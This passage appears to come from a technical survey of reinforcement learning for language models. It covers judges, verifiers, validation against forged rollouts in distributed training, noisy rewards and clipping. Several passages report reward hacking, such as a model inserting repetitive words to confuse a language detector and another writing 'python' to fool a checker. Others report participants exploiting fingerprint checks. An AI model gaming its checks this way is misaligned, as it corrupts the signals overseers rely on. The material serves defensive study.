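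Blagoev and colleagues tested another general safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. It gave little protection and slowed normal learning.

### Checking whether the model could have written the answer

The first check works only if all machines hold the same model. The recipient runs the finished answer through its own copy, and a single pass gives the probability of every token in its context. Honest machines in these experiments chose every token from the 50 most likely, so the recipient rejects an answer if any token falls outside the top 50.

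This check stopped the irrelevant text and the unsafe code, but not the needlessly long answers, which the model itself had written. It also missed the false arithmetic, probably because a wrong digit is often among the 50 most likely tokens.

In principle the check rejects no honest successes, since every honest token comes from the permitted 50, but small numerical differences between machines could push a token just outside the list. The rarity of the whole answer doesn't matter. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, but it passes if each token was in the top 50 at its position.

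### Asking a judge model

The second check also works when the machines hold different models. A separate language model with 14 billion parameters, the judge, reads the problem and the answer, looks for errors and irrelevant material, writes its criticisms, and then accepts or rejects the answer. The answer keeps its reward if the judge accepts it and gets 0 if not. A wrongly rejected success therefore stays in the group and counts as a failure.

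In training, the judge completely stopped the irrelevant text and the unsafe code. False arithmetic spread for about 50 steps before the honest models unlearned it. The judge did not stop the long answers, which were correct and on topic.

Blagoev and colleagues also measured how often different judges accepted good and bad answers. "With reasoning" means the judge wrote its criticisms before deciding.

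| Judge | Good solutions accepted | False arithmetic accepted | Irrelevant text accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, with reasoning | 74.75% | 1.54% | 3.75% |
| 14B, without reasoning | 95% | 19.44% | 86% |
| 7B, with reasoning | 83.2% | 7.4% | 38% |
| 32B, with reasoning | 96% | 1.23% | 37% |

Reasoning made the 14B judge much better at catching bad answers, but it also made the judge wrongly reject about five times as many good ones. The 32B judge accepted nearly all good solutions and caught nearly all false arithmetic, but it let through more than a third of the answers with irrelevant text. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that larger models concentrate on the task and ignore irrelevant additions.

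The good solutions were the worked ones that came with the GSM8K problems, not answers from the model being trained. A small model's early successes are likely to be clumsier, so the judge may reject more of them.

The models in training could not replace the separate judge. When they judged incoming answers themselves, they ended up accepting everything, because they received no feedback on their verdicts and accepting a high-reward answer always raised their reward.

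### What random rejections cost

Suppose first that the judge rejects each success with probability r, regardless of its content, and never counts a failure as a success. The average difference between the rewards of successes and failures falls from 1 to 1 − r, so the expected gradient is (1 − r)∇p. For the 14B judge with reasoning, r is about 0.25, so the expected gradient has about three quarters of its original length.

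In the earlier two-action example, raising the success rate from 1% to 10% takes about 127 units of time with this judge and about 100 with its more lenient version. It takes 95 units without any filter and at least 5,140 with a three-sigma rule on rewards.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding result for GRPO. It defines J as the share of correct answers that a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. For the judge above, J is 0.75. Rejecting correct answers also lowers σ, which offsets part of the loss. With very large groups, a hard problem therefore loses only about 13% of its signal. With groups of 12 and a success rate of 1%, the loss is closer to a quarter, because about 24% fewer groups contain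 an accepted success.

In experiments on programming problems, Rad and colleagues found that accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested random rejection on arithmetic problems. Rejecting half of all correct answers, twice the judge's rate, delayed learning, but they report no significant effect on final accuracy. But their models solved about 20% of the problems at the start, so successes were not rare.

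A delay matters if the training budget is fixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model in Rad and colleagues' experiments scored 16.0 when J was only 0.3 and most of the errors were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 with error-free rewards.

### When the judge rejects unusual solutions

Blagoev and colleagues report only an average acceptance rate of 74.75%, so their results don't show whether each good solution has about a one-in-four chance of rejection or the judge always rejects the same quarter of them. The judge generates its words partly at random, so some of its rejections are probably random too.

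The second case is much worse for rare successes. Suppose only an unusual method solves a problem, the model finds it in 1% of rollouts, and the judge always rejects it. Every recorded reward is then 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

If the judge accepts a more common method for a problem but rejects a correct, unusual one, training makes the unusual method less likely. In a group of 12 answers with one accepted and one rejected success, the accepted answer has an advantage of 3.32 and the rejected one has −0.30.

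Some evidence suggests that wrong rejections concentrate on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that, like this judge, had no reference answers. It rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the rejections within the hardest quarter were random, learning there would take about twice as long (186 units in the example). The harm would be greater if the checker always rejected some kinds of correct solution. The rejection rates come from a fixed set of answers, not from a training run.

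Checkers that compare an answer with a key also make errors in clusters. In one study in the survey, errors on eight rollouts for the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of the correlation. In another study, correcting a rule-based checker's wrong rejections raised final accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) objects that an average error rate shows how many correct answers are lost but not which ones. It tests checkers with rewritten answers that provably mean the same as the original, so any rejection is an error. An operator could test a judge the same way by rewriting correct answers in different notation. Testing it on unusual solution methods would be harder, because no mechanical rewrite turns one method into another.

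Models can sometimes learn despite a consistent bias in the checker. In the most extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly every correct answer. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay than with milder errors.

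The models could recover because they already occasionally produced a correct answer that the checker would accept. A hard problem with only one workable method offers no such alternative. Egashira and colleagues similarly argue that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there, however long it trains. In Rad and colleagues' equations, too, a success rate of exactly zero never rises.

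### Running the check or the generation again

By the two-worlds argument, a validator cannot distinguish real successes from forged ones by their rewards alone. If it also has the text, it can apply the reward rule again and catch a machine that reports a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. A forged text with the right answer would still pass this check, and anyone with the answer key can write one.

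To catch such a text, the validator must find out where it came from. A language model chooses its tokens with random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. If the validator has the same model, prompt and seed, and its software gives bit-identical results, it can reproduce the text exactly. Any difference shows that the sender did not follow the agreed procedure. Blagoev and colleagues say that this could be the perfect defence for machines with identical models, but they leave it to future work.

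The seed also has to come from someone other than the sender. Otherwise the sender could generate many answers and choose which one to submit, and that answer would pass.

Regenerating the text distinguishes the two worlds because the result doesn't depend on how rare the success is. In the earlier example with a success rate of 1% and an attacker share of 0.5%, a server needed about 1,600 rewards to establish that some successes were real. With regeneration, one confirmed success is enough, and finding a success takes 100 rollouts on average.

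Checking rare successes also takes little compute. At a success rate of 1%, regenerating every reported success adds about 1% to the compute used for generation. Validators would still need to spot-check failures, since an attacker could send many misleading ones. The added compute also stays this low only if there is a validator that everyone trusts. If one of 64 machines succeeds and each of the other 63 regenerates that answer, the total compute nearly doubles.

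Neither kind of rerun corrects a false success caused by a mistake in the reward rule, because the rerun applies the same faulty rule. Correcting it requires a different check, such as a second judge.

### Checks in working systems

Large training runs have used a test that takes less compute than full regeneration. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from computers contributed by the public. The team ran the trainer and the validators on machines it trusted. While generating an answer, each contributor's machine recorded compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations. A validator then ran the finished text through the model and compared the fingerprints.

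This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Validators checked a random subset of the submissions and usually finished within a minute. They also confirmed that each machine had answered the problems assigned to it. If a file failed, the system penalised the machine that submitted it and removed that machine from the pool.

One rule resembles an outlier filter. It rejected any answer that stopped before the maximum length unless the model had given the final end-of-text token a probability above 10%. Honest sampling sometimes picks a less likely ending, so this rule can reject genuine rollouts, including successes.

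Otherwise, the system kept groups with rare successes. It collected rollouts until it had a full batch of groups whose rewards differed within the group, so one success among 16 rollouts could still contribute to training. Rewards on mathematics and programming rose substantially. But the team had first removed problems that a smaller model almost never solved, so the run is a weak test of how the system handles very rare successes.

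A later system, grail, paid anonymous participants to generate rollouts. According to Templar Research's *grail-v0*, validators recomputed the rewards and compared fingerprints at 16 token positions. A participant who guessed a fingerprint would have at most a 0.16% chance of passing at one position, and almost no chance of passing at all 16. A mismatch led to a ban of about two hours, and there were almost no false alarms.

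A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it, and some participants exploited this. Validators therefore also checked the probability the model assigned to each token, focusing mainly on the least probable tenth. Honest rollouts occasionally failed this test, so validators banned a participant only if a significant fraction of the sampled rollouts failed. A participant whose successes regularly used unlikely tokens would still have risked a ban.

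In grail's first reported run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate on competition mathematics problems rose from about 3% to 41%. A centralised run with similar settings gave nearly the same result. This is better evidence about rare successes than INTELLECT-2 provides, but it is a single run, and some of the early gain may come from learning the required answer format.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used grail to train two 7-billion-parameter models, with three runs each. First-attempt accuracy rose by 50.1 percentage points on mathematics and 49.4 on programming. They were studying how to compress model updates, so their results show that training can succeed with these checks but not how many honest successes the checks rejected. On 10 April 2026, grail's operator,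 Covenant AI, left the network that hosted it, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*.

The first version of grail also selected rollouts after collecting them, for efficiency rather than security. Participants produced three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer could use, so the trainer ranked groups by a score that combined reward per token with the spread of advantages and kept only the highest. If answers are equally long, a group with one success among 16 has an eighth of the reward per token of a group with eight successes. A lone success could therefore pass every test of its origin and still be dropped before training because its group ranked too low.

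## Removing suspected false successes in arithmetic training

A reward rule can record false successes even when every machine reports its results correctly. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Budianu and Bejar, compared a filter that discards unlikely successes with one that keeps them. The project used MaxRL, a training method that gives rare successes more weight than GRPO does. The extra weight increases both the benefit of a real success and the harm from a false one.

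### How MaxRL weights rare successes

Ordinary policy gradient methods raise the success rate p, averaged over prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) introduced MaxRL, which raises the average of log p instead, as supervised training does when it maximises the likelihood of the right answer. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so when a prompt has a success rate of 1%, its gradient gets 100 times the weight it would under the ordinary objective.

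As shown earlier, ∇p/p is also the average score vector of the successes. MaxRL can therefore estimate it by adding up the score vectors of the successes in a group and dividing by their number, K, where REINFORCE would divide by the group size G. With a baseline, a success gets the advantage

(G − K)/K

and a failure gets −1. In a group of 16, a lone success has an advantage of 15, compared with 3.87 under GRPO. If half the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of 1 under both methods. A group with no successes produces no update.

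On a hard prompt, many groups contain no success, so MaxRL only approximates the gradient of log p. Tajwar and colleagues show that its expected gradient is ∇p times (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))/p. For p = 0.01 and G = 16, this factor is about 14, while GRPO's is about 3.7. In the earlier two-action example, MaxRL with groups of 16 would take about 7.6 units of time to raise the success rate from 1% to 10%, while the ordinary policy gradient would take 95. Some of this difference is due to MaxRL's larger steps.

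Tajwar and colleagues measured results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. It was also 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO at finding correct answers by repeated sampling when a perfect checker picked them out. In a longer test on grade-school problems, GRPO's pass@k fell far below that of the starting model, while MaxRL's stayed above it for much of the training.

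These experiments assumed a reliable checker. If the checker wrongly accepts one failure in a group of 16, that false success gets an advantage of 7/9, or about 0.78, when the group has eight real successes, but 15 when it has none. False successes therefore get the most weight on the hardest prompts, which also have the most failures that could be wrongly accepted. If the checker has a 10% chance of reversing each label and the success rate is 1%, it records 11 false successes for every real one.

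Random errors of this kind do not change the direction of the average update. With a flip rate f, the recorded success rate is f + (1 − 2f)p, and its gradient is (1 − 2f)∇p. But recorded successes are no longer rare, so MaxRL gives the prompt much less extra weight. At p = 0.01 and f = 0.1, the factor of 14 falls to about 6.1, and most of what remains in each group is noise from false successes.

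### The Countdown experiment

In the Countdown puzzle, the model must reach a target number using given numbers and basic arithmetic. For example, it can make 46 from 3, 7 and 25 as 25 + 3 × 7. A program can check the answers exactly, so Budianu and Bejar could add errors to the labels and know which ones were wrong. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters for 50 steps, using groups of 16 and flipping each label with 10% probability. They tested it with correct labels.

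To save memory, the training code computed advantages from all 16 rollouts but gradients from only eight, keeping up to six recorded successes. This left out many of the failures that would normally balance the successes, so the training may have been more sensitive to false successes than ordinary MaxRL.

Their main remedy, which they call a curriculum, reduces the weight of groups with few recorded successes. It multiplies a group's update by

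min(1, (K/m)^m)

where m starts at 4 and falls to 1 during training. At m = 4, a group with one recorded success has 1/256 of its normal weight, and a group with two has 1/16.

They combined this with filters based on the probability the model gave to each answer, averaged per token. One filter drops the least likely success in a group, because it is probably an error, along with the most likely failure. Another drops the most likely success, to keep the model from settling on a single way of solving the puzzles.

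| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label errors | 0.513 | 0.760 | 0.780 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 0.298 | 0.700 | 0.740 |
| Flipped, with down-weighting | 0.419 | 0.730 | 0.760 |
| Flipped, with down-weighting, least likely success dropped | 0.470 | 0.685 | 0.700 |
| Flipped, with down-weighting, most likely success dropped | 0.421 | 0.745 | 0.780 |

Label errors greatly reduced the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but with 32 attempts it still solved nearly as many puzzles as it did without the errors. Each filter was used with down-weighting, so the third row is the right comparison for both. Relative to that row, dropping the least likely success raised pass@1 by 0.051 but lowered pass@32 by 0.060. Dropping the most likely success made almost no difference to pass@1 and raised pass@32 by 0.020.

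Budianu and Bejar attribute the loss at pass@32 to the removal of real but unusual solutions. When they ran the first filter on rollouts with no label errors, it still removed some from about a fifth of the groups.

They conclude that robustness comes from preserving varied solutions rather than from detecting wrong labels. The results only partly support this. Down-weighting produced most of the recovery in pass@1, and early in training it is itself a strong filter against rare successes. Unlike the other filters, it judges a whole group by its number of successes. With 10% of labels flipped, only about 7% of groups without a real success reach four recorded successes, compared with about 85% of groups for a puzzle the model solves 30% of the time. The rule therefore keeps most of the groups that errors alone would be unlikely to produce.

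The rule also relaxes over time. Budianu and Bejar suggest that the model first learns from puzzles it already solves fairly often, and that this raises its success rate on harder ones before their groups receive full weight. A puzzle whose success rate stays at 1% would gain little from this, since most of its recorded successes would still be false when the rule relaxed.

These results come from student work with one run per setting. Budianu and Bejar consider differences within 0.02 inconclusive, and pass@1 varied by more than that between runs at higher error rates. Every pass@32 value they report is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests a test set of 50 puzzles. If so, the fall from 0.760 to 0.700 is a difference of three puzzles. The experiment illustrates how a filter can improve single-attempt accuracy while losing rare solutions, but it is too small to establish the size of the effect.

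### Requiring a second judge to agree

The case for some kind of filter is still strong. Budianu and Bejar took recorded answers to 50 puzzles, flipped labels at random and calculated how much of MaxRL's gradient weight would go to false successes. The share was 4.5% when they flipped 1% of labels, 30.8% at 10% and 42.1% at 20%. With 10% flipped, about 80% of the puzzles without a real success got a false one.

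In a small simulation with 12 possible actions per prompt, flipping 10% of labels reduced MaxRL's pass@1 from 0.665 to 0.455. The pass@1 of RLOO, an ordinary policy gradient method, fell only from 0.891 to 0.827. MaxRL scored lower than RLOO even without label errors, so the simulation does not represent the tasks on which MaxRL does well. It does show that giving extra weight to rare successes can make label errors more harmful.

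A later test used an agreement gate, which records a success only if both the checker and a second judge accept the answer. If the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability f and the judge does so independently with probability q, both accept it with probability fq. With a simulated judge at q = 0.1, the share of gradient weight on false successes fell from 30.8% to 4.0%.

A real judge, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters, accepted 25.5% of wrong answers and rejected about 6% of correct ones. It reduced the share of successes that were false from 30.8% to 12.4%. Like the judge models used against attackers, and unlike the filter on unlikely successes, the gate reads the answer, so nothing in its design makes it reject a success for being rare.

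For a puzzle with a success rate of 1%, the real judge would reduce false successes per real one from 11 to about three. The factor on ∇p would rise from 6.1 to about 9.8, compared with 14 without errors. An ordinary policy gradient would benefit much less on average, because J from the previous section rises only from 0.80 to 0.82. The gate also removes some real successes, so it is worth using mainly when the training method gives rare successes extra weight.

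These figures come from recorded answers, and Budianu and Bejar did not train the Countdown model with the gate. The test also favoured the gate, because the checker's errors were random flips, independent of the judge's errors. If a fraction ρ of the checker's false successes also fool the judge for a shared reason, the rate of false successes becomes ρf + (1 − ρ)fq. At f = q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the gate lowers this rate only from 10% to 5.5%. Shared errors are common in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

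Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) more directly compared judging answers by content with judging them by popularity in *TRUER*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter judge for test-time reinforcement learning with majority voting, using separate, labelled problems and giving extra weight to wrong majorities and correct minorities. If the judge rejects the most common answer, it checks the second most common and can reward that one instead.

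On 92,160 recorded answers to competition problems, the judge removed 73.1% of the false successes, while the number of correctly rewarded answers fell by 2.1%. Filters based on the size of the majority lost more correct rewards for a similar reduction in false ones. The judge also eliminated the update from about 18% of the groups that would have produced one. Accuracy still rose in training for all nine combinations of model, task and judge.

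### How much verifier errors matter

Two 2026 papers disagree about how harmful such errors are. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on short Python problems, using groups of 16 programs per problem. The reward was the share of unit tests a program passed. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse every test result in its group. The average test score late in training was 0.890 without errors. It stayed within one percentage point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and was two percentage points lower at 30%, though the margins of error allow somewhat larger losses.

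In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) took a data set from earlier research in which every answer key was supposed to be a wrong answer from the model itself, and found that at least 16.4% of the keys were correct. After removing those, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, also in groups of 16. Compared with training on correct keys, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all were. With all keys wrong, pass@k for k above 1 was lower than the untrained model's.

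Zhu and Kang also tested five modified algorithms with half the answer keys wrong. All five, including one that was given the true error rate, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. They then corrected 372 of 600 real examples of turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected set were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected set.

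Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to differences in the kind of error. Random reversals of the reward partly cancel out over time, but a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer at every visit. If the key came from the model's own mistakes, the model already tends to give that answer. A wrong key also causes every correct answer to that problem to be recorded as a failure.

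The error rates are not comparable either. Reversing half of all groups leaves no information on average about which programs pass their tests, and the best score Plesner and colleagues reached at that rate was 0.599, compared with 0.900 without errors. When half the answer keys are wrong, the other half still reward correct answers every time. At a 10% error rate, both papers report small losses.

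The main experiment by Plesner and colleagues also leaves out lone false successes, the error that matters most for rare successes. It reverses whole groups, so if every program in a group fails all its tests, every program is recorded as a success. The rewards remain equal, and the tests provide no learning signal. When they instead reversed rollouts individually with a probability of 10%, the type of error in the Countdown experiment, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing whole groups at the same rate gave 0.891. The individual reversals had only two runs, but the difference is in the expected direction.

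Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, argue that training reinforces a wrong answer key only if the model can produce an answer that matches it. This implies that random keys should be nearly harmless, but when Zhu and Kang used random numbers as keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. One possible reason is that a chance match is usually the only recorded success in its group, so GRPO gives it close to the largest possible advantage.

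False successes are most dangerous when they share a pattern that the model can learn. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Such a collapse can begin from a very low rate of false successes, so a filter that removed rare successes early could have prevented serious damage in this case.

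*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested the role of shared patterns by letting the checker accept one wrong answer on each of 64 prompts. The experiment varied how many prompts had the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the overall rate of false successes fixed. Training made a wrong answer more common if it was accepted on many prompts and less common if it was accepted on few, because all prompts share the model's parameters.

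This may explain why a real but imperfect set of tests did little harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming problems, using either their original tests or a much larger set. About 9% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set, and roughly half of those were actually wrong. After 400 steps, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. The wrong programs had little in common. On the problem that produced the most lasting errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different.

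In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false success. All of the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that failed the larger test set, and this could not be detected from the rewards. Given a confirmed wrong program and a genuine success, two leading language models would rank them correctly from the code alone about 89% to 96% of the time.

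## Clipping updates to unlikely tokens in language-model training

Clipping can reduce a real success's effect on the policy even when the success has passed every check on its reward and text. PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how much one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability, and they allow the smallest changes for tokens that were already unlikely. On a hard problem, those tokens may be what distinguished the one success from the failures.

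### How the clip works

For each token, both methods take the probability ratio ρ between the current policy and the older version that produced the rollouts. They add this term to the objective that training maximises:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces a ratio ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range, where ε is usually 0.2. If A is positive, the term stops growing when ρ reaches 1.2, so its gradient is zero and the token gets no further credit from this batch. If A is negative, the same happens when ρ falls to 0.8. The gradient stays nonzero if a token with positive A has become less likely or one with negative A has become more likely, so training can still correct those changes.

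On fresh rollouts every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect until the policy has moved away from the one that produced the data. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that generates 8,192 rollouts at a time and divides them among 16 updates, so clipping can affect every update except the first.

Each of those rollouts contributes to only one update. A token in a success therefore loses its credit mainly when updates on other rollouts have already made it at least 20% more likely. This can easily happen to a word that many successes share, but is less likely for a step that appears in only one success. Numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it can also shift the ratios. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that these shifts are largest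 for unlikely tokens.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio further but does not cap the ratio. Updates on other tokens can still raise it above 1.2.

### How little room an unlikely token has

With ε = 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.01 stops being reinforced once its probability reaches 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the clip never stops this token from rising. The same is true of every token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

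Unlikely tokens also reach the clipping limit sooner. In the earlier two-action example, a small step in favour of the right action raises its probability p by a relative amount proportional to (1 − p)², which is about 98 times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.9.

If each batch raises a token's probability by exactly 20%, the token needs 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5. At 28% per batch, corresponding to an upper clipping limit of 1.28, it needs 16. These totals include only batches in which the token appears in a successful rollout. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success only about 15% of the time, so at first the scarcity of successes probably slows learning more than clipping does.

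Qi and colleagues object to using the ratio at all. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, although less than 0.01 of the total probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 of the probability, but the ratio is about 0.81, which is still within the clipping limits. They instead limit the estimated change in the whole distribution over next tokens. In their tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, this method was more stable than GRPO and gave better results on competition mathematics.

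*BandPO* (2026) similarly argues for limits that depend on a token's probability. A fixed upper limit loose enough to let rare tokens become meaningfully more likely could allow a token with probability 0.8 to rise by 4.0, although it can rise by only 0.2 before reaching 1.

### Which tokens the clip affects

DAPO reports that the tokens that hit the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2. This is weak evidence that clipping does harm, because the most likely tokens can't hit the limit and the average doesn't show whether the lost credit mattered.

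The team noticed that entropy fell quickly in ordinary PPO and GRPO runs, until the rollouts for some prompts were nearly identical. Their remedy, Clip-Higher, raised the upper limit to 1.28, which kept entropy higher and made the answers more varied. They left the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

The direct gain in accuracy was small. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. The table shows average accuracy in per cent as the team added changes one at a time.

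| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the maximum length | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + only groups with both successes and failures | 50 |

Clip-Higher added two points, but it might have added a different amount if the changes had been introduced in another order. The higher entropy may also have helped the later changes, especially the last, which depends on groups with mixed results.

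Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, examined which tokens were clipped while training a 7-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly. The clip affected about 1% of tokens. Many that hit the upper limit were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which models often use to drop one line of reasoning and start another. They tended to appear where the model was unsure what to write next. The upper limit applies only to positive advantages, so these words lost credit in answers that had scored well.

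When Liu and colleagues raised the limit, entropy fell at first and then rose, instead of collapsing. But they identified the words by their frequency among clipped tokens, without comparing it with the words' overall frequency. The reported accuracy gains come from a combination of changes, so they don't show how much the lost credit reduced accuracy.

### A separate bias against rare correct answers

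Removing the clip would not fully protect rare successes. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found that GRPO neglects unlikely correct answers even with a single update per batch, when the clip has no effect.

They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, where a program can check every step, so false successes were not a concern. In training, the model made 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems, and they tested it on 200 others. After training with GRPO, the model solved substantially more of the test theorems when allowed up to 16 attempts at each. But with the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512, it solved fewer than the original model.

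He and colleagues then ranked the attempts within each group from the first 800 training problems by their probability under the original model. Training was more likely to have raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, and it had almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones.

Success over many attempts depends on these rare proofs. If a single attempt succeeds with probability 1/512, raising that probability by a fifth lifts pass@512 from about 63% to 70% but hardly changes pass@1. The same relative increase from 1/8 has almost no effect on pass@512, which is already close to 100%.

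The GRPO objective itself does not favour likely answers, so He and colleagues suspect that the optimizer causes the bias. But the exact policy gradient can also produce it. For example, a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each answer might give one correct answer a probability of 30% and another 1%, with the remaining 69% spread over many rare wrong answers. At first, the common correct answer grows at a relative rate of 0.145 per unit of time, and the rare one shrinks at a rate of 0.055. The success rate rises, but the rare answer loses more probability to the common answer's growth than it gains from its own successes.

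The proposed remedy is the unlikeliness reward, which is

R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G)

R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. The rank goes from 0 for the most likely attempt in the group to G − 1 for the least likely. A valid proof therefore receives a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely attempt and almost 1 if it is the least likely.

This has no effect when only one attempt succeeds, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling of a single nonzero reward. It only shifts credit among several valid proofs of the same theorem, though the shift can be large on easy theorems. For example, if 31 of 32 attempts are valid, the mean reward is about 0.84, so the dozen most likely valid proofs get negative advantages.

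He et al. also tried making two or three passes over each batch. The first steps may push the likely proofs past the upper clipping limit, leaving later steps to act mainly on unlikely proofs still within it. Clipping would then help rare successes, because the bias has already made the probabilities of likely proofs grow faster. Each extra pass added about 70 seconds per batch, and training became unstable with four passes.

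The table shows how many training theorems each version solved. Every version saw each theorem only once, so these theorems were new to the model when it attempted them.

| Training | Theorems solved out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three passes | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one pass | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 8,065 |

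The unlikeliness reward substantially improved results on the held-out theorems with many attempts, but slightly worsened them with one or two. The modified versions also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. A control run with only the stronger penalty prevented the decline with many attempts but did little better than the original model.

In a larger run with 11,000 theorems, the two-pass version raised pass@128 on the held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. An existing model trained with GRPO, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, reached 87.5%. On the standard benchmark miniF2F, the older model scored higher, with 51.2% compared to 50.6% for the new one.

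### How groups miss rare answers

A rare correct answer may also be missing from the group altogether. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) proves that such an answer gets no direct credit under GRPO, with or without clipping. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of G rollouts produces an update but contains no example of a given rare kind of correct answer:

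(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is the success rate and τ is the probability of the rare kind. With p = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, this happens in 49% of groups of two, 92% of groups of eight, 72% of groups of 32 and 8% of groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update because all their rewards agree, and very large groups usually include the rare answer. The commonly used sizes in between carry the greatest risk.

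Plyusov and colleagues therefore shrink the updates from groups with many successes. They tested this with three training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, using groups of eight. Average pass@256 on mathematics rose from 64.1% to 70.3% with GRPO, from 69.3% to 72.5% with DAPO, and from 73.2% to 76.8% with CISPO, which keeps the gradients that PPO's clip would remove.

GRPO has the tightest upper clipping limit and the lowest starting score, which is consistent with the idea that clipping lowers performance. The methods also differ in other ways, so clipping may explain only part of the gap. The gain with CISPO suggests that the neglect of rare answers is a separate problem.

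Plyusov and colleagues report no loss in pass@1. But when Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) tested the same remedy on three models in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, it scored 0.7 to 2.7 points lower than GRPO on pass@1 and 1.5 to 3.2 points higher on pass@64.

Lochab and colleagues' method keeps the total credit for correct answers the same but gives more of it to the less likely ones. It raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. Pass@1 stayed within 0.3 points of GRPO's for two models and fell by two points for the smallest. They also explain why the neglect of less likely correct answers gets worse over time. The more likely of two correct answers appears in more rollouts and gets more total credit, which makes it even more likely. Once an answer's probability is far below 1/G, groups rarely contain it and its probability is unlikely to recover.

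In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) sort the correct answers in a group by method, which they identify from characteristic words and symbols. If three methods appear four times, twice and once, GRPO divides the credit among them 4:2:1, while their rule divides it about 1.3:1.15:1. The rule improved results on AIME problems, mainly with many attempts. It also includes an outlier filter, which cancels the adjustment for some one-off solutions that look anomalous.

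### What clipping protects

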